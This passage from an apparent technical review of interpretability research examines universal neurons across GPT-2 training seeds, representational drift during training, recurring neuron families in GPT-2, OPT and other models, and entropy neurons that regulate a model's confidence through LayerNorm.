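Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons and layers as GPT-2 Small, but its share of universal neurons is almost the same as GPT-2 Medium's. Size could still explain the difference between the two GPT-2 models, which have the same settings in the last four rows. Something else would then have to lower the share in Pythia-160M, such as its training text or its lack of dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network during training. Three models are too few to separate these possibilities.

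Shi and colleagues raise a different objection, about the measure. Excess correlation is the correlation between real neurons minus a rotated baseline. If the baseline grows faster with model size than the correlation between real neurons does, the share of universal neurons will fall even if the neurons match just as well. They suggest using a baseline that is fixed across sizes. They don't measure whether the rotated baseline grows this way.

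A rough calculation suggests that if real neurons matched equally well in both sizes of GPT-2, GPT-2 Medium's baseline would have to be much higher than GPT-2 Small's, by about 0.14. In Nandan and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Small, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced the share of universal neurons from 5.71% to 2.41%. At that proportional rate, the threshold would have to rise by about 0.14 to reduce the share from 4.16% to 1.23%.

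The larger number of candidates in GPT-2 Medium wouldn't produce such an increase. If the correlations with random mixtures follow a normal distribution, the best of 98,304 is only about 5% higher than the best of 36,864, which would raise a baseline of 0.25 to about 0.26. For the baseline to reach 0.39, the larger model's activations would have to vary along less than half as many directions as the smaller model's, even though its layers are wider. This is possible, since a few directions can account for most of the variance in a layer. But size alone wouldn't explain it, because Gurnee and colleagues found almost identical distributions of the baseline, raw and excess correlations in GPT-2 Medium and the smaller Pythia-160M.

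Redundancy may be part of the answer. GPT-2 Small has more neurons whose weights closely resemble those of another neuron in the same model, and semi-matching lets several such neurons match the same neuron in another model. If model a has ten neurons for one common word and model b has only one, all ten can count as universal. This could raise the share of universal neurons without the two models having more distinct features in common. One-to-one matching would show how large this effect is.

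Van der Wal and colleagues trained models from ten seeds at each of five sizes, which would allow a cleaner test of the effect of size than comparing GPT-2 with Pythia. So far, results from larger models show that a type of neuron can recur across models, but not what fraction of neurons would match between two seeds. Wu, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that regulate a model's confidence, a type first seen in the GPT-2 study, in models as large as LLaMA2 7B. Dravid and colleagues found more matched pairs in larger networks, but larger networks have more neurons to match, so the number of pairs can rise even if the share of neurons that match falls.

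### Universal neurons during training

Nandan and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small models from the same collection at three points in training. They used 5 million tokens of text, again with model a as the reference. The percentages of universal neurons were:

| Training steps | Threshold of 0.4 | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
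| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the 0.5 threshold, their final share is noticeably higher than Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%, and the different definition is probably one reason. The first version of their paper applies the threshold to each pair of models separately, and the table averages the four results. Gurnee and colleagues instead apply the threshold to a neuron's average excess correlation, so a neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, which average 0.475, isn't universal. By the pairwise definition, it is universal relative to two of the four models. Because more neurons lie just below the threshold than just above it, variation between pairs moves more neurons above the threshold than below it.

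The smaller text sample may also matter, particularly for neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 would fire about 50 times in 5 million tokens and 1,000 times in 100 million. Training was also only three-quarters complete at 300,000 steps.

Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early and become steadily more common. The table shows growth at every threshold, but most of that growth happened before 200,000 steps. At 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training, the share of universal neurons was already 83% of its value at 300,000. Most of the emergence therefore happened before the first measurement, and studying it would require checkpoints from the first 100,000 steps.

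They also found that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at a later checkpoint, compared with the roughly 5% we would expect if the later set were chosen at random. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the layers just before the middle of the network. The rate was slightly lower between 100,000 and 300,000 steps than between neighboring checkpoints.

This allows for some turnover. If 80% of the universal neurons at 100,000 steps stayed universal, they made up 3.8% of all neurons at 200,000 steps. The other 1.8%, or about a third of the universal neurons at 200,000 steps, would have become universal since then. Some of these changes must be trivial, such as a neuron's excess correlation rising from 0.49 to 0.51.

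A neuron counts as universal at a checkpoint if it closely matches some neuron in the other model at that time. It could therefore stay universal while responding to one thing at 100,000 steps and another at 300,000, by matching a different neuron each time. This seems unlikely to happen often, but Nandan and colleagues didn't correlate a neuron's activations at one checkpoint with its own activations at another, which could have ruled it out.

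### Removing universal neurons

Nandan and colleagues then tested whether universal neurons matter to the model's predictions. They removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero, then measured the increase in loss and the KL divergence, Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)], averaged over positions in the text. Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of token x before and after the removal. Removing universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, while removing non-universal ones changed them very little. The researchers conclude that universal neurons are causally important and form the core of what the model has learned.

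This conclusion depends on which non-universal neurons they removed. They write that they removed all of them, which in GPT-2 Small would be nearly 35,000 of the 36,864 MLP neurons, or about 94%. It is hard to believe that a language model would perform almost as well after losing that many. The result is much more plausible if they removed a smaller control group, but they don't describe one or mention matching the two groups by number.

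The paper doesn't mention matching neurons by weight either. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing them takes more out of the residual stream whenever they fire. Removing other neurons with equally large weights might do similar damage. A convincing test would pair each universal neuron with a non-universal neuron from the same layer that has similar weights and fires about as often, then compare the effects of removing equal numbers of each. Until someone runs that test, the existing experiment supports the claim that removing universal neurons does harm, but not that their universality contributes to the harm.

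Universal neurons are already near zero on most tokens, so setting them to zero has almost no effect there. A typical non-universal neuron is active far more often, and zeroing it also removes its average contribution, which later layers are adapted to. Other things being equal, removing non-universal neurons should therefore be more harmful, and this feature of the method works in favor of the paper's conclusion.

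Removing universal neurons did by far the most damage in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues suggest that these neurons encode critical low-level information. Errors in the first layer also pass through all eleven later layers, which could magnify them. Removing the first layer's non-universal neurons had little effect, so position in the network doesn't fully explain the damage, but this comparison has the same problem with numbers and weights.

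### Drift within a single training run

Universal neurons seem fairly stable, but many other neurons may never settle into a fixed role. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed the neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained largely to write programs, across two trillion tokens of a single training run. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it compared with the same token in other roles. These 7,373 neurons are the element's carriers.

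A set of carriers depends partly on the test prompts. Wilam therefore drew two sets of prompts from the same design, and the resulting sets of carriers overlapped by 84%. Wilam counted only changes beyond the remaining 16% as drift.

For 16 of the elements, the grammar makes a certain next token necessary or likely, so Wilam could also measure how well the model had learned them. The loss at most of these positions stopped falling within the first 4% of training, but the carriers of all 169 elements kept changing until the end. Late in training, about 35% of the carriers changed beyond the noise level over 50,000 to 100,000 steps. To check that the method could have detected an end to the drift, Wilam added artificial endings to the data. The method detected 99% of the abrupt endings but missed gradual ones that began after about a trillion tokens.

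As training went on, the model came to depend more on whichever neurons were carriers at the time. At 4 billion tokens, removing them raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing the same number of random neurons. The difference grew to 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 nats at the end of training. Wilam also took the neurons that had been carriers at 84 billion tokens and removed them at the end of training. Only 14% of them were still carriers, compared with 5% expected by chance, and removing them was not clearly worse than removing random neurons. Matching the number of neurons is an advantage over Nandan and colleagues' experiment, but Wilam didn't match the random neurons' weights to those of the carriers.

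The drift is partly reversible. Of the neurons that left a set of carriers, 57% later returned, compared with 17% of similar neurons that were outside the set at the same moment. Wilam describes a lasting pool of neurons that can represent an element, with the model using a changing sample of them.

The weights behave similarly. In the one layer that Wilam examined, they kept moving, but later steps partly canceled earlier ones. With Adam, each step changes a weight by about the learning rate η, so D independent steps would typically move it by η√D. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% of that distance early in training and 30% late. The carriers' weights moved about as far as those of randomly chosen neurons. OpenCoder's learning rate was constant during this period, which may have kept the drift going. The drift slowed for every element in a separate final phase with a lower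 learning rate, but the mix of training data also changed in that phase, so either could be the cause.

Wilam regards these results as compatible with the persistence of universal neurons. The two studies select very different neurons. Universal neurons are the few with close counterparts in other models, whereas every Python element has 7,373 carriers by definition, however weakly some of them respond. The average neuron is a carrier for more than eight of the 169 elements. A neuron could also stop being a carrier of one element without becoming less universal. Wilam studied only one training run, so we don't know whether the more stable carriers would be the ones with counterparts in another run.

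If most neurons in GPT-2 drift in the same way, it is less surprising that they don't match across seeds, since they wouldn't closely match their own earlier versions in the same run either. Comparing each model with its checkpoint from 100,000 steps earlier, using the same correlations and rotated baseline, would show how much of the mismatch between seeds also appears within a single run.

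## Recurring neurons grouped by what activates them

Most universal neurons in the GPT-2 models respond to something simple, such as a particular word or a position in the passage. Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of them into families, several of which also appear in much larger language models.

### Scoring an explanation

To sort neurons automatically, the researchers wrote several hundred tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it is in capitals or contains a digit. Some labels came from the model's vocabulary and others from spaCy, a program that tags words with their part of speech and grammatical role. The score is the share of a neuron's variance that disappears once we know the label:

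1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is the label, β is the fraction of tokens labeled 1, and σ² is the variance.

Suppose a text has ten tokens, two of which are the word "on". A neuron's activations are 4 and 6 on those two and 0 on the rest, with a variance of 4.2. The variance is 1 among the "on" tokens and 0 among the others, so the weighted average is 0.2 and the score is 1 − 0.2/4.2 = 0.95. If the neuron also activated at 5 on one unrelated token, the score would fall to 0.56. A very rare second trigger would hardly lower the score, so even a high-scoring neuron could be polysemantic.

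For a yes-or-no label, the score equals the squared correlation between the neuron and the label. If neurons from two seeds each score 0.95 on the same label and are more active when it applies, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.90, so two good detectors of the same thing always match. But two neurons can also match closely while responding to something that no test covers.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the families qualitatively, without giving each one's share of the universal neurons. The table counts layers from 0.

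| Family | What activates it | Typical layers | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word | 0 and 1 | The most common family |
| Alphabet | A single letter | Same as other unigram neurons | 18 of 26 letters |
| Previous-token | The token before the current one | 4 to 6 | Over 25 examples |
| Position | The token's place in the passage | 0 to 2 | Over 20 examples |
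| Syntax | Grammatical features, such as plurals | Throughout | Over 25 examples |
| Context | A topic or type of text | – | Over 30 examples |

### Words, letters and previous tokens

A unigram neuron activates almost exclusively when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. GPT-2 has up to four tokens for each common word, depending on capitalization and whether a space comes first. The same letters can also be a whole word ("an"), start a longer one ("anagram") or appear in the middle of one ("gigantism"). Many unigram neurons have near-duplicates that respond to the same letters, and some of these near-duplicates respond differently to the three cases.

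Alphabet neurons are unigram neurons that respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. For 18 of the 26 English letters, at least one such neuron has an excess correlation above 0.5. The other eight letters may well have neurons just below this threshold.

Gurnee and colleagues discovered previous-token neurons after noticing one that activated when the previous token contained a comma. They shifted the labels by one place, reran the unigram tests, and found many more. An MLP processes each position on its own, so attention must first have copied information about the previous token to the current position. They point out that such neurons may give a model several redundant routes for the same information. Removing one component could then have little effect even if the model normally uses it.

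### Position, grammar and topic

The test for position neurons comes from Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. It measures the mutual information between a token's position and whether the neuron is active:

I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

T is the length of the passages, f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. A neuron whose activity doesn't depend on position scores 0, and one that is always active in the first half of a passage and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69. Voita and colleagues call a neuron positional if it scores above 0.05. This threshold excludes some clear cases. For example, a neuron that is always active at the first 10 of 2,048 positions and never after them scores only 0.03, although position completely determines its activity.

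Syntax neurons respond to basic grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* found that in the residual streams of 12 language models, single coordinates on the models' own axes distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than coordinates on rotated axes did. These coordinates aren't MLP neurons, but the result suggests that grammatical information doesn't lie along entirely arbitrary directions.

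Context neurons respond to a subject or a type of text. One is active in medical writing, and three others respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America, respectively. Many are always active in non-English text. These neurons are hard to find automatically because no list of topics is complete. Gurnee and colleagues used the Pile's categories plus topics they had labeled by hand, and they acknowledge that many interpretable neurons remain unclassified. Unigram neurons are much easier to test for, which may partly explain why they seem to be the most common family.

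### Why use neurons for information the model already has

GPT-2 computes its first residual stream vector from the token's identity and absolute position, as *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes, so both are available before any neuron acts. If a unigram neuron always has activation c on its token, it adds the same vector, c·w_out, to the stream each time. Unigram neurons are puzzling because training could have put that vector into the token's embedding and used the neuron for something else. Position neurons are puzzling for the same reason.

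Gurnee and colleagues suggest that embeddings can't hold all the relevant information about a token, so neurons create an "extended" embedding with more capacity. But the neurons write to the residual stream, which has no more dimensions than the embedding. A more specific possible reason is that GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent incoming tokens and to predict outgoing ones. A neuron could adjust a token's input vector without changing how the model predicts that token. If so, Pythia should have fewer unigram neurons, because it has separate input and output vectors.

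Timing could also matter, because the first attention block reads the residual stream before any MLP neuron writes to it. Neurons can therefore change the vector that later layers receive without changing the one that block used.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes early MLP layers as performing "detokenization", or turning raw tokens into more useful concepts. For instance, a neuron could help distinguish the English verb "die" from the German article. A fixed embedding can't do this because the meaning of "die" depends on the surrounding words. Detokenization explains neurons that combine several tokens well, but it is a weaker explanation for a unigram neuron, which responds to a single token regardless of context.

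Unigram neurons probably do something useful. They are common in the first layer, where Nandan and colleagues harmed the model most by removing universal neurons, though their experiment didn't test unigram neurons separately.

### Token detectors in OPT models

Voita and colleagues found similar families in OPT, a series of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is active if its output is above zero. They ran the models on more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics and online discussion, and recorded which neurons were active.

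Token detectors are neurons that are active if and only if the current token belongs to a small set. A neuron qualifies if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activity and it is active at least 95% of the time when those tokens appear. The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million MLP neurons. Most respond to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

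Larger models have more of these neurons, and models with at least 13 billion parameters have many even in the first layer. In the 66-billion-parameter model, no single layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together detect over 10,000 because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers do not. Larger models also have more neurons that detect particular sequences of two or three tokens. The number of three-token sequences detected rises sharply at 30 billion parameters.

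For more than 80% of the token detectors, the outgoing weights point away from the tokens that activate them. A neuron that detects "weather", for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions" as the next word while suppressing "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model removes the current token's identity before predicting the next token. This may be another reason to use neurons for token identity. Early layers use the current token's identity, but an embedding can't remove itself from the residual stream afterward.

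In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in Llama models. At the last token of a multi-token name or word, information about the current and previous tokens fades rapidly in the early layers.

However, the layers where neurons remove information may depend on the architecture. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied 12 newer models whose neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream. In these models, neurons that subtract a direction they detect were mostly in later layers, whereas in GPT-2 they are mostly in early layers. The comparison with OPT is less direct because Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons by their weights, while Voita and colleagues found token detectors by their activity.

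### Positional neurons in OPT models

In OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, the most common positional neurons are oscillatory, meaning they switch on and off in alternating ranges of positions. The second layer of the smallest model has ten strongly oscillatory neurons with similar patterns, each shifted relative to the others, so that together they cover every position. Larger models have no oscillatory neurons. Their positional neurons follow broader patterns, such as never being active beyond a certain position.

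Voita and colleagues also trained two 125-million-parameter models on less data, one with position embeddings and one without. Both developed positional neurons, but only the model with position embeddings developed oscillatory ones, which appeared between 150,000 and 300,000 training batches. Positional neurons are less puzzling in the model without position embeddings, because no embedding supplies the position.

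The OPT study compares models of different sizes, not models trained from different seeds. It shows that kinds of neuron recur, but not that particular neurons have a match in another run. For example, a second run could also learn ten oscillatory neurons, but with every pattern shifted slightly so that none closely matches a neuron in the first run. If a neuron is on and off for equally long ranges, shifting its pattern by a quarter of a cycle reduces its correlation with the original to 0. The GPT-2 experiment provides evidence of matches for some position neurons, which passed the threshold for excess correlation across seeds.

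Some kinds of neuron don't recur in every model. OPT's 350-million-parameter version has positional neurons, but it has no dead neurons and its early layers are less specialized for particular tokens. Voita and colleagues point to one difference in its design, which applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block instead of before it.

### Dead neurons

Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if it was never active across more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Dead neurons were common in the first half of the network and essentially absent from the second. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons were active less often.

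Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited number of simple patterns, so a wide layer can have neurons dedicated to individual patterns. Later layers handle far more concepts than they have neurons, so every neuron is in use. Some apparently dead neurons may respond to rare patterns. A neuron that activates on average once per 20 million tokens would have about a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of that size.

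We usually match neurons across runs by correlating their activity, which doesn't work for dead neurons because they always output zero. We would learn nothing about what the networks learned by pairing dead neurons with each other, since any pairing would fit equally well. The proportion of dead neurons in each layer can still recur across runs.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, measured this proportion in small language models. They counted a neuron as active if it fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens, so a neuron could count as inactive after far less silence than the 20 million tokens required above. In their main six-layer model, 13.3% of first-layer neurons and 95.6% of last-layer neurons were active. The first layer had the lowest share of active neurons at all four learning rates they tried, ranging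 from 13.3% to 37.4%.

They also report a second set of results for what appears to be the same configuration. The share was 22.7% in the first layer and 98.2% in the last, and the four middle layers were within 4 percentage points of the original results. If the two sets came from separate training runs, the pattern across layers is fairly reproducible, but the first layer's exact share is not.

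Training seems to produce this pattern systematically. In the main model, 97% of first-layer neurons were active in the first batch, so most of those that ended up silent became silent during training. Wild and Anderson took the neurons that were silent after 50,000 steps, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the remaining 950,000 steps. This had no detectable effect on accuracy, but doing the same to randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse. Early silence isn't always permanent, since 12.2% of last-layer neurons were silent in the first batch and became active later.

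Dead neurons are harder to define in GPT-2 because GELU doesn't set all negative inputs to zero. An input of −2 gives an output of about −0.045, and −3 gives about −0.004. A neuron whose inputs always stayed in this range would be dead with ReLU, but its output would still vary slightly with GELU. Correlation ignores scale, so these tiny variations could produce a match even if they hardly affected the model.

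Researchers therefore have to choose what counts as active. Gurnee and colleagues count values above zero. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) ranks neurons by the absolute value of their activation and counts the top 1%. Small negative values can affect the output. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the language model OLMo-7B whose small negative values make the word "again" more likely. OLMo-7B uses the Swish nonlinearity, which behaves much like GELU.

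### Why models have near-duplicate neurons

Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to be duplicates. For example, they found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a passage. They left this marker out when computing correlations, so if these neurons passed the threshold, their activity on other tokens must have matched too. A model could apparently save space by replacing two identical neurons with one whose outgoing weights are twice as large. The paper offers five possible reasons why this doesn't happen.

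The first is weight decay, although it gives no lasting advantage to splitting a ReLU neuron. Suppose a neuron's squared incoming weights sum to 1 and its squared outgoing weights sum to 4, for a penalty of 5. Two copies with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights half as large would together produce the same output, with a penalty of 2 each, or 4 in total. But a single ReLU neuron could also reach a penalty of 4 by increasing its incoming weights and decreasing its outgoing ones until both sums were 2. GELU neurons can't be rescaled exactly in this way, so weight decay may still favor some splitting in GPT-2.

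The second is dropout, which could make backup neurons useful if it removed individual neurons. These models instead apply dropout to the MLP's output. This removes the same output coordinates for every neuron, so a duplicate that writes to those coordinates offers no protection.

Third, duplicates may be left over from earlier in training, when they were useful. This is unlikely for most of them, because weight decay should gradually shrink neurons that no longer help, and universal neurons tend to have large weights.

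The fourth is that the neurons are only partly duplicates. Two polysemantic neurons might respond to the same common word but to different rare features, so their activations would look nearly identical over most text. The unigram neurons that respond differently to whole words and word fragments are specialized in a similar way.

The fifth is ensembling, in which several neurons estimate the same feature with partly independent errors. If k neurons have independent errors with variance σ², the error of their average has variance σ²/k. This makes more sense for an uncertain judgment, such as the topic of a passage, than for the identity of the current token. But even a unigram neuron may have some error, because the first attention block has already added information from other tokens to the stream it reads.

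Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons' weights within each model and found very few literal duplicates. They take this as evidence for partial duplication and ensembling. Universal neurons had much more similar counterparts within their own model than other neurons did, so the researchers suggest that duplication may be fairly uncommon overall.

Shilov and colleagues tested for redundancy among the six Llama-3.1-8B neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers, then removed members of the group and measured the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and the new ones. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place and between 0.06 and 0.07 after removing any one of them. Removing the most important pair raised it to 0.65, and removing all six raised it to 4.56.

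This resembles an ensemble whose members contribute unequally. The six neurons are in different layers, and Shilov and colleagues didn't test whether they activate on the same inputs, so they may not be duplicates in Gurnee and colleagues' sense. Other groups were much less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

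## Recurring neurons grouped by what they do to the output

Neurons also fall into recurring families based on how they affect the output. Some raise or lower the scores of particular next tokens. Others change the model's confidence or reduce the effect of attention heads. As with the families defined by inputs, a family can recur across seeds even if its individual neurons don't match.

### Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

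GPT-2 turns the final residual stream vector x into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

p = Softmax(W_U LayerNorm(x))

The unembedding matrix W_U has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens. A neuron with activation a adds a·w_out to the stream, where w_out is the neuron's column of W_out. If we ignore the normalization for now, this changes the token scores by a·W_U w_out. The vector W_U w_out therefore lists how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score per unit of activation, and we can compute it without running the model on any text. Raising one token's score by 1 multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7. Raising all the scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

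This method, direct logit attribution, leaves out whatever a neuron does through later layers, so it works best for late neurons. It also treats the number that LayerNorm divides by as fixed, which can cause large errors. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the exact direct effects of attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The average error was 49% of the average effect. They didn't measure the error for neurons.

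### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues computed W_U w_out for the universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium and found several common patterns. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a related set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. One example raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a related set, such as tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A partition neuron raises the scores of one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't, so it roughly favors starting a new word over continuing the current one.

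The distribution of the numbers in W_U w_out is enough to tell these neurons apart. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and three hypothetical neurons affect them as follows:

| Effect on the scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 200 tokens by 1 | 0.004 | 15.7 | 248 |
| Lowers 200 tokens by 1 | 0.004 | −15.7 | 248 |
| Raises half the tokens by 1, lowers the rest by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

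High kurtosis means that a neuron's effect is concentrated on a few tokens, and the sign of the skew distinguishes prediction neurons from suppression neurons. Partition neurons have distinctively high variance. By these measures, almost all the universal neurons in GPT-2 Medium's later layers are prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

The measures don't show whether the affected tokens have anything in common. A neuron that raised 200 unrelated tokens would have the same skew and kurtosis as one that raised 200 tokens that are all years. Counts based on these measures may therefore include neurons with no clear interpretation.

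### Prediction first, suppression last

To see where these neurons occur, Gurnee and colleagues computed the same statistics for every neuron in all five GPT-2 Medium models. They replaced the raw products with cosine similarities, so that neurons with large weights wouldn't dominate. Prediction neurons became steadily more common after about the middle of the network, but at the very end suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. The pattern was very similar in all five models.

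Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result. Unlike GPT-2, these models don't share input and output vectors, which suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on sharing them.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) extended the comparison to 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, and suppression neurons were most common in the final layers. The proportions of these neurons varied much more across models than the order in which they appeared. In the Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, which is five to eight times their density in GPT-2.

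Lad and colleagues also applied W_U to the residual stream after each layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions moved quickly toward the model's final prediction in the layers where prediction neurons became common. Some late neurons may only strengthen a prediction that the stream already contains. In newer models, Gerstner and Schütze examined several late neurons whose output had the same meaning as the input they detected.

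In 2022, Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts. Gurnee and colleagues' results suggest that late layers also build predictions by suppressing concepts.

### Why suppress a likely token

A neuron that suppresses years is active far more often when the next token is a year, even though it then lowers the score of the correct answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons fire when a token is plausible but not certain. They also found several prediction and suppression neurons for the same set of tokens. They explain these neurons as an ensemble, as they did for some near-duplicate neurons.

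Suppose the prediction neurons lead the model to assign a 95% chance that the next token is a year, but years follow only 87% of the time in such contexts. Suppression neurons that lower the score for a year by 1 would bring the estimate down to 87%. The average loss on whether a year comes next would fall from 0.43 to 0.39, even though the suppression neurons usually make the right answer less likely.

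This explains why suppression can be useful, but the firing pattern is weak evidence for an ensemble. Lowering the scores of years makes little difference unless a year is already a likely next token, so any useful year-suppressing neuron would have to fire mainly in those contexts, whether or not it belonged to an ensemble.

Lad and colleagues tested the ensemble idea more directly. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations of 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons whether the next token was the ending "-ing". Classifiers using several neurons beat every single-neuron classifier, and some beat the model's own average accuracy. The comparison with the model is not quite fair, because the classifiers only had to answer yes or no while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary. Several neurons would also do better than one if each covered different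 "-ing" words. To establish an ensemble, we would need to show that the neurons estimate the same thing on the same inputs and make independent errors.

### Entropy neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found another kind of neuron by looking at those with the largest weights, which weight decay penalizes. The neuron with the 15th-largest weights in GPT-2 Medium's model a is L23.945, neuron 945 in the last layer. Its W_U w_out has the lowest variance of any neuron in the model, so it hardly changes any token's score relative to the others. This was puzzling because a neuron in the last layer can affect only those scores.

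The explanation involves the final LayerNorm, which subtracts the average coordinate from x and divides the result by its standard deviation:

1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream.
2. W_U almost ignores the direction of this vector, so the vector barely affects the scores directly.
3. The vector makes the stream larger overall, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number.
4. All the scores shrink by the same factor, which evens out the probabilities but leaves the tokens in the same order.

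For example, suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, so the first has a probability of 87%. The neuron adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and three quarters as long. By Pythagoras's theorem, the stream is now 1.25 times as long, so the scores shrink to 3.2, 1.6 and 0, and the first token's probability falls to 80%. The entropy −Σ p log p, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, rises from 0.44 to 0.58.

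To test this, Gurnee and colleagues fixed L23.945 at various activations and did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising L23.945's activation greatly increased LayerNorm's divisor and the entropy, while mostly preserving the ranking of the tokens. They named L23.945 an entropy neuron.

A neuron in the previous layer, L22.2882, has the opposite effect. Its output weights have a cosine similarity of −0.886 with those of L23.945, whereas two random directions in a stream of this width typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.03. Activating L22.2882 reduces the divisor and makes the model more confident. It can shrink the stream only if the stream already has a component along that direction to cancel. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that the model may maintain one or more directions for its overall uncertainty. Model a of GPT-2 Small has an even more striking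 pair.

Fixing a neuron's activation doesn't show how the model normally uses that neuron. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a higher activation of the entropy neuron sometimes lowered the entropy, so the full mechanism may be more complicated.

### How the output matrix ignores a direction

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained why entropy neurons have so little direct effect. When they split GPT-2 Small's W_U into its singular directions, the strengths of the last dozen or so dropped sharply to almost zero, even though W_U turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores and so could use every direction in the stream. They call these weak directions an effective null space. The six entropy neurons they studied wrote almost entirely within this space, whereas a random vector would have only about an eighth of its length in 12 of the 768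 directions.

They then measured how much of each neuron's effect passes through LayerNorm. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and recorded the change in loss twice, once letting LayerNorm's divisor change and once holding it fixed. For example, if the loss changes by 0.04 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, LayerNorm accounts for 75% of the effect. The two measurements differed substantially for the entropy neurons, but not significantly for 100 random neurons.

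Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in every model family they examined. Normalization accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. Dropout may partly explain the difference. W_U had a more pronounced null space in a version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout than in one trained without it. Stolfo and colleagues measured only W_U in this comparison, so it doesn't show that dropout produces more entropy neurons.

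Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium. They replaced its changing divisor with a constant in one place at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went. Holding any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average activation raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place weakened these neurons' effect but didn't eliminate it. The model without LayerNorm was overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 for the original, although Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the entropy neurons' effect is only part of the reason.

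### What entropy neurons do on ordinary text

Entropy neurons seem to reduce a model's confidence in its predictions. Stolfo and colleagues studied neuron 11.2378, in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, by preventing its activation from rising above average. This slightly improved predictions that were already correct, but increased the loss on confident mistakes. In one passage, "Mesotherapy" was misspelled as "Mesotheraphy". After "Mes", the model confidently predicted the correct spelling, and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting loss.

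The neuron is especially active when text repeats itself and the model is therefore very confident about what comes next. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by exact copies. Limiting the neuron's activation during the copy lowered the entropy by up to 70%, compared with up to 20% in natural text with repeated six-token phrases.

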